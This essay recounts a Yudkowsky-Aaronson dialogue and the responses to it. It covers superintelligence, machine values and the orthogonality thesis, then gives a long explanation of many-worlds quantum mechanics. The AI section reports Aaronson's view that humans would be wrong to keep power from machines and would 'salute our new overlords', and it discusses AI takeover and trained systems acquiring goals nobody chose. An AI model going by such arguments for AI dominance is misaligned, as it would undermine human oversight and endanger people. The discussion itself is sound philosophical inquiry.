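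Stephen Harris objected that AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, is uncomputable, and asked why anyone should think Yudkowsky's self-improving AI was computable. But a self-improving program does not have to be ideal. It only has to keep finding versions better than the current one. Computational complexity might make each improvement harder to find than the last, which would slow the process, but the general theorems of complexity theory do not establish where it would stop or whether that point is near human ability.

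In 2008 a reader complained that nobody could discuss greater-than-human intelligence without defining it. Aaronson answered that we could at least recognize some signs of it, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, "in 1 second or less". William Newman thought this was much too high a bar. He wrote that "singularity" might be a fair description if machines were only ten or a hundred times better than people at designing and manufacturing AIs.

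Newman's standard is more useful, because a machine that finds what specialists have missed for years is important whether it takes a second or a month. Such a machine could matter greatly even if Aaronson was right that people could understand it. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, which is the idea behind the P versus NP question. People may therefore be able to follow a machine's results with no hope of producing them or predicting what it will find next.

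### Guilt and machine values

Computational limits don't determine what a machine would want. Yudkowsky and Aaronson discussed that question in a short segment titled "How to guilt-trip a machine". Viewers wrote little about it, but the title raises the problem of whether a moral argument could influence a mind that its makers can no longer control.

In his essay, Aaronson had written that people would have to recognize the rights of machines that demanded them with originality, humour and wit, and that he would "salute our new overlords" if those machines then made humans obsolete. A reader called roland asked whether people wouldn't just try to keep their power. Aaronson said they would, and that they would be wrong to. He thought humans would be obliged to heed the machines' arguments, but this does not show that human arguments would have any effect on the machines.

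Yudkowsky later gave his reasons for doubting that they would, and challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which he denied. Caplan (2016) quotes them. One was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any compact goal, roughly one with a short specification. Yudkowsky included under it the claim that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who truly judges an action wrong has some motive not to do it. If that view is false, a machine could understand human ethics perfectly and predict exactly what people would condemn, without caring. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed.

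Guilt also depends on having more than one value. A person feels guilty about breaking a promise for money because they care about honesty as well as money. A machine with only one goal would have no other value to weigh against it, so it would treat a reproach only as information about what humans are likely to do. Its makers would have to give it a conscience before anyone could appeal to one.

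### Food, sex and higher mathematics

Yudkowsky and Aaronson next discussed whether such a machine would keep to one goal. At 25:02, according to a transcription by the viewer Steve in the comments on Aaronson's post, Aaronson said of humans that "no matter how intelligent they are they just seem pushed constantly upstream" towards things such as food or sex. About two minutes later, in another viewer's paraphrase, Yudkowsky asked why Aaronson, if he was assuming that a machine could be given one stable value, also assumed that it would acquire other values nobody could control. Aaronson answered that this was how humans worked. Around 27:30, by Steve's account, he gave higher mathematics as an example of something people want even though it does not serve their genes.

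He was apparently arguing by analogy that a clever machine would be pulled away from its assigned purpose, as people are from theirs. Food and sex are poor examples because they are among the oldest drives that evolution built into people, not later distractions from some other purpose, and intelligence has not removed them. If the analogy holds, it suggests that a machine would keep its original goals however clever it became, as Yudkowsky believed.

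Mathematics is a better example. Natural selection did not favour people who proved theorems about infinite sets, yet some people devote their lives to doing so. Steve thought that Aaronson was equivocating when he fell back on this example, but it does show that a mind can come to want things that the process behind it never selected for. Yudkowsky could reply that mathematics comes from curiosity, pleasure in patterns and the wish to impress other people, all of which evolved. A machine with one goal might study mathematics too, but only as long as doing so helped it reach that goal.

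Yudkowsky had discussed the human case in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. Evolution promotes genes only according to how many copies of themselves they produce, so it might have made creatures who cared only about spreading their genes. Such creatures would have no interest in birth control, but humans invented condoms. The essay's answer to the dialogue's puzzle would be that humans have many values because evolution is too crude a process to write a goal directly into a brain. The viewer who paraphrased Yudkowsky's question similarly suggested that genes have limited control over the brain, which largely organizes itself.

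An engineer who could write a goal directly into a machine would not have this problem, and Yudkowsky's question is hard to answer for such a machine. If its makers have given it a single stable value, they need some reason to expect a second. Mitchell Porter had explained the danger of such a machine in the same comments. He also answered Sidles, who suspected that people were projecting their own moral flaws onto computers. Porter argued that an AI not shaped by evolution could have almost any goals, and that people were instead projecting when they expected it to develop a humane outlook by itself, because they were treating it as a person.

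Yudkowsky's question assumes that a machine's goals can be programmed, which has since become a much less safe assumption. Engineers adjust a modern neural network repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it. As with evolution, selecting for a result does not guarantee a mind that wants that result. Aaronson's worry about values that nobody chose therefore fits such systems better than it fitted the machine in Yudkowsky's question. Yudkowsky's essay about evolution explains why better than Aaronson's remark about food and sex does.

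This had become a central fear by the time of the 2023 discussion that Aaronson posted on his blog. The recording opens with a warning about something smarter than humanity "whose preferences we could not shape". Gary Marcus replied that he thought extinction unlikely but expected that machines might cause mayhem, because nobody knew how to make them do what people wanted. In 2009 Yudkowsky had asked why a machine with one stable value should acquire others, but for trained systems the harder problem is giving the machine that first value.

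## Many-worlds and confidence in speculative claims

In the second half of the dialogue, Yudkowsky and Aaronson discussed what happens when someone measures a quantum system, which physicists have argued about since the 1920s. Yudkowsky thought many-worlds was obviously the answer. Aaronson accepted nearly all the physics behind it but didn't agree that it was obviously right.

### One electron, two results

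An electron has a property called spin. A detector that measures spin along a vertical axis always gives one of two results, up or down. But a physicist can also prepare an electron in a combination of the two, called a superposition:

(|up⟩ + |down⟩) / √2

Each part has an amplitude of 1/√2. Squaring an amplitude gives the chance of that result, here one half. This is the Born rule.

Between measurements, the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation is linear, which means that each part of a superposition changes as it would have done alone. A working detector reads "up" for an up electron and "down" for a down electron, so a superposed electron should put the detector into a superposition as well:

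(|up, detector reads up⟩ + |down, detector reads down⟩) / √2

A physicist who looks at the detector should join the superposition in the same way, but in practice she sees only one reading. This conflict between the equation and what people observe is called the measurement problem.

Textbooks usually add a second rule to quantum mechanics: when someone makes a measurement, the state "collapses" at random to one of its parts, with the chances given by the Born rule. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed doing without the collapse rule. All the parts then continue to exist, each containing a physicist who has seen one result. Odom (2026) presents this in *The Quantum Many-Worlds Interpretation, Simply Told* as a question about what reality would look like if everything obeyed the same quantum equation.

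Decoherence explains why the two physicists never notice each other. If someone instead measures the original electron along a horizontal axis, the result is always "right", because the amplitudes for "left" cancel. This cancellation is called interference. An electron that is simply up or down gives left and right equally often, so physicists can use interference to distinguish a superposition from ordinary uncertainty about which state the electron is in.

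They record the difference in a table of numbers called a density matrix. For the electron and detector together, the two numbers on the diagonal are the chances of each reading, and the two off the diagonal measure how well the readings can interfere. Every air molecule that hits the detector ends up in a state that depends slightly on the reading, and this shrinks the off-diagonal numbers. If each molecule multiplied them by 0.99, a thousand molecules would make them about 23,000 times smaller. To restore the interference, someone would have to reverse the motion of every molecule.

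### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky had made his argument in a series of posts in 2008, including *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*. LessWrong's introduction to the series, *Quantum Physics and Many Worlds*, describes the controversy as a proving ground for his ideas about reasoning, such as how to apply Occam's razor.

He argued that collapse would be unlike any other law of physics. The known laws are linear and local (nothing has an immediate effect far away), and collapse would be neither. He wrote that a theory with only one world needs a process that "magically causes blobs of configuration space to instantly vanish". One viewer who liked his arguments in the dialogue listed them as linearity, locality and objectivity.

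Suppose a physicist prepares two electrons so that their vertical spins are always opposite, and sends them to different cities. If measuring one collapses the state of both, the other acquires a definite spin at the same instant. But in special relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant. Many-worlds avoids this problem with locality because nothing happens to the distant electron. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) lists the removal of both action at a distance and fundamental randomness among the view's advantages.

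Yudkowsky's preference for many-worlds is compatible with valuing simplicity because his version of Occam's razor penalizes extra laws, not extra objects, so a theory is no worse for implying a large universe. A reader of his 2008 post went further and argued that the larger universe can be simpler to describe. Describing a world in which a thousand spin measurements each had a particular random result takes a thousand bits to list the results, while a universe containing every possible sequence needs no list.

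The argument is strong against collapse as a physical event, but many-worlds is not the only alternative to collapse. Another reader of the post asked whether Yudkowsky was neglecting stronger rivals in favour of "academically popular but daft ones". In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. The theory has no collapse, but it needs an extra equation and is explicitly non-local. Many physicists also use collapse only as a step in a calculation, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Scott Aaronson's cautious optimism for the MWI* complained that Yudkowsky refused to acknowledge this. Someone else replied that introductory textbooks do present collapse as a physical process.

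A LessWrong post called *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation* went further, arguing that the competing theories were still too messy for anyone to compare their simplicity.

Many-worlds also has trouble with probability. Suppose the electron's amplitudes are √0.9 for up and √0.1 for down. The measurement still produces two parts with a physicist in each, so it is not clear why she should expect "up" nine times out of ten. In the LessWrong thread on the dialogue, a reader mentioned that David Deutsch and David Wallace claimed in 2007 to have derived the Born rule from decision theory. The reader's source called their arguments highly controversial.

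Specialists still disagree about the many-worlds interpretation. *The minimalism of many worlds* (Wallace, 2025) defends a picture with neither probability nor collapse at the fundamental level. *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Blackshaw and Franklin, 2026) reports that advocates consider many-worlds the only realist interpretation that can recover the successes of quantum theory, including its relativistic versions. It also says that the modern form treats worlds as patterns in the wave function, an idea that remains philosophically controversial.

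The viewer who had listed Yudkowsky's arguments objected to one remark. Yudkowsky had seemed to say that many-worlds, by removing non-locality, helped to unify quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The viewer thought this was very misleading and that Aaronson was right to be confused by it. The real obstacle to unification is that renormalization, the usual method for removing infinities from a quantum theory, does not work in any straightforward way for gravity, and many-worlds does not change that. A reply explained that "relativity" had meant special relativity. The remark was sound on that reading, but the viewer reasonably complained of overreaching that had needlessly made Yudkowsky's position look suspect.

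### What decoherence might leave out

A commenter on the dialogue suggested that decoherence answered questions such as where the energy for all the extra universes comes from. Aaronson said that this question rested on a misunderstanding of quantum mechanics. The total energy is an average over the branches, weighted by their squared amplitudes, so branching does not add to it.

He accepted that decoherence explains why large objects show no interference. But he asked "whether you're done then", or whether connecting the theory to experience takes something more. Jim Graber, another commenter, split the problem into two steps. First, decoherence removes the off-diagonal numbers, leaving one half and one half on the diagonal in the spin example. Then the physicist looks at the detector and describes what she sees with a one and a zero. Graber thought this second step obviously needed explaining,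 whether one called it collapse or splitting.

A believer in many-worlds can reply that the second step happens only from her point of view. The full state still contains both readings, and she is in one part of it. This reply is consistent, but it relies on an assumption about where conscious experience is found, and Aaronson was unsure about that assumption.

### Why argue about it

Vladimir Levin, one of Aaronson's readers, asked why anyone got worked up about interpretations that all predict the same experimental results. Aaronson agreed that the predictions are the same, at least for any experiment possible in the foreseeable future, but gave four reasons to care anyway.

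An interpretation can suggest ideas that people then test. Bohmian mechanics led John Bell to his inequality, which limits how strongly the results of distant measurements can be correlated if each particle's results are fixed in advance and nothing travels faster than light. Experiments have found correlations above that limit. Aaronson similarly credited many-worlds with helping to inspire quantum computing, and added that interpretations also differ in elegance. Interpretations also suggest different ways to extend quantum mechanics if it turns out not to be the final theory.

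Aaronson's other two reasons concerned minds. First, he thought people who worry about how consciousness relates to the brain can hardly avoid worrying about quantum mechanics too. He no longer worried about consciousness himself, because even someone who solved the problem would have no way to communicate the solution. Second, he pointed out that the interpretations might predict different results if someone could put a brain into a superposition.

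When a reader called Sim asked what he meant, Aaronson explained that many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics both allow, in principle, an interference experiment on very different states of your own brain. He said that theories in which collapse is a physical process, or in which consciousness causes it, don't allow such an experiment. He was not sure what, if anything, Niels Bohr's Copenhagen interpretation predicted, and suspected that Bohr might have forbidden the question.

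In the electron example, an assistant in a perfectly sealed room measures the superposed electron's vertical spin. Someone outside then reverses every interaction in the room, returning the assistant's brain to its earlier state, and measures the electron's horizontal spin. If there was no collapse, the original superposition is restored and the result is always "right". If the assistant's measurement caused a collapse, the electron is either up or down, and the result is "right" only half the time.

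A LessWrong commenter later proposed a version that left the assistant undisturbed. She would copy her result onto a second electron, and the experimenter would compare the two electrons' horizontal spins. This would not work as described, because her memory would still record the result, and any such record destroys the interference. For the same reason, she could not leave the room and report having seen both results. Sim had wondered how anyone could observe their own superposition. In this experiment, the evidence for the superposition is in the electron, and nobody observes their own.

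### Branches and computing power

Another LessWrong reader was suspicious of many-worlds because of computational complexity. If physics produces so many universes so easily, the reader asked, why can't their inhabitants use them to solve exponentially hard problems? A state of 300 spins can have 2^300 parts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet quantum computers apparently gain only a limited advantage from this. The reader wondered whether nature must also obey a complexity limit and prunes some of the universes.

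Yudkowsky replied that most worlds might need pruning, as in Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal, in which larger branches disrupt very small ones. But he did not think pruning could leave only one world without violating special relativity, linearity and several other principles. He suggested that the reader might be arguing for something like "the sort of deep revolution in QM that Scott wants", a new formulation in which reality contains no more than the fastest possible computer in a single world could calculate. He called the reasoning behind it strange, and added that even this formulation should allow more than a polynomial number of worlds, since quantum computers do speed some things up.

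The reader was pleased to hear that Aaronson shared the concern about complexity. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know whether Aaronson did and had meant only that he wanted some deep revolution.

The puzzle is weaker than it looks, because a complete list of probabilities for 300 ordinary coin tosses also has 2^300 entries, and nobody expects to compute with them. Cancelling amplitudes helps solve some problems, but nobody can read the answers in the other branches, so a universe can contain far more than its inhabitants can use. One viewer reported that, about 50 minutes into the dialogue, Aaronson described quantum computers as using the computational power of many worlds, provided they exist. The viewer rightly noted that this cannot test many-worlds, because every interpretation of quantum mechanics predicts the same speedup.

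### Calling it obvious

Yudkowsky wrote that many-worlds is "an obvious fact, if you have all your marbles lined up correctly". The prerequisites included basic quantum physics, special relativity and the mathematics of Occam's razor. On this view, someone may call a contested claim obvious if the argument for it is short and the people who reject it, however many, have missed a step.

In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012), Aaronson granted that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory describes the whole universe and no later discovery changes the picture. But he thought its supporters were wrong to compare it with the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun, because he could hardly imagine a finding that would put the Earth back at the centre, whereas a single experiment might rule out the other branches.

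Aaronson's example was a proposal by the physicist Dirk Bouwmeester and colleagues to put an object into a superposition of two slightly different gravitational fields. He expected the experiment to confirm quantum mechanics, but nobody had tested the theory under those conditions. He had bet $100,000 that large quantum computers were physically possible, but he would not give "much more informative odds than 50/50" on whether linearity extended to everyday objects and the gravity of the whole universe.

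The novelist Greg Egan asked in the comments whether gravity might destroy the interference through ordinary decoherence, without any collapse. Aaronson agreed that it might, but said that if the process were irreversible for some fundamental reason, he would no longer feel forced to believe in parallel copies of himself, even though the equations would be formally intact.

Many-worlds cannot be more probable than the assumption that quantum mechanics holds at every scale. Aaronson gives that assumption about even odds, so even a flawless argument from it would make many-worlds only about 50% likely. Yudkowsky would give it much higher odds because quantum mechanics has passed a century of tests. They disagree about how far past success justifies extrapolation. Neither has made an elementary mistake, and "obvious" is too strong a word for an answer to that question. Yudkowsky had warned Aaronson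 against mistaking ignorance for knowledge about AI timelines, and Aaronson is following much the same advice when he is cautious about untested physics.

Several viewers disliked Yudkowsky's certainty. The first commenter on Aaronson's post found him very confident for someone discussing things nobody had ever seen. Levin called him pushy and condescending. On LessWrong, a reader who considered many-worlds the most plausible interpretation still disliked his "gung-ho attitude".

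Aaronson told Levin that this side of Yudkowsky's thinking had sometimes bothered him too. But he refused to ignore an argument because its author sounded like a know-it-all child, partly because people had often treated him that way. He said that anyone explaining evolution to a creationist would probably sound just as exasperated, and that Yudkowsky considered his own conclusions equally settled. Levin agreed but replied that Yudkowsky had been talking to a respectful expert with an open mind. The comparison therefore explains Yudkowsky's manner well but does not justify it. Aaronson defended the LessWrong community on similar grounds in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago*, asking critics to debate its ideas instead of dismissing its members as privileged, awkward nerds.

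Many LessWrong readers thought Aaronson had been too agreeable. One said the conversation took place entirely on their "home turf", with Aaronson fighting "a rearguard action without saying anything game-changing". Another found it a little bland because Aaronson preferred looking for agreement. A third wished he had raised technical problems, such as the origin of the probabilities, instead of purely philosophical ones. One reader who had studied physics, however, could see that many-worlds was consistent but not why it was so far ahead of the alternatives, and said Yudkowsky's posts had not helped.

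Aaronson later moved closer to many-worlds as a way of thinking, without accepting it as settled fact. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2021), he called every interpretation a crutch for reaching an understanding that doesn't need one. He said he was a "Many-Worlder" only in the sense that Everett's crutch worked best for most of his students. When asked whether the other branches are real, he answered that nobody knows what makes even this one real.

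Later, Yudkowsky wrote on Aaronson's blog that he kept wondering whether to take the time to persuade him. Aaronson was happy to talk, but said he still could not make a factual belief in many-worlds "pay rent", Yudkowsky's own phrase for the rule that a belief should affect what a person expects to observe. Aaronson asked why consciousness could not follow one branch at random instead of spreading into all of them, and said he had already taken everything of clear value to physics from the interpretation. He invited Yudkowsky to estimate the probability of telling him something he had not considered.
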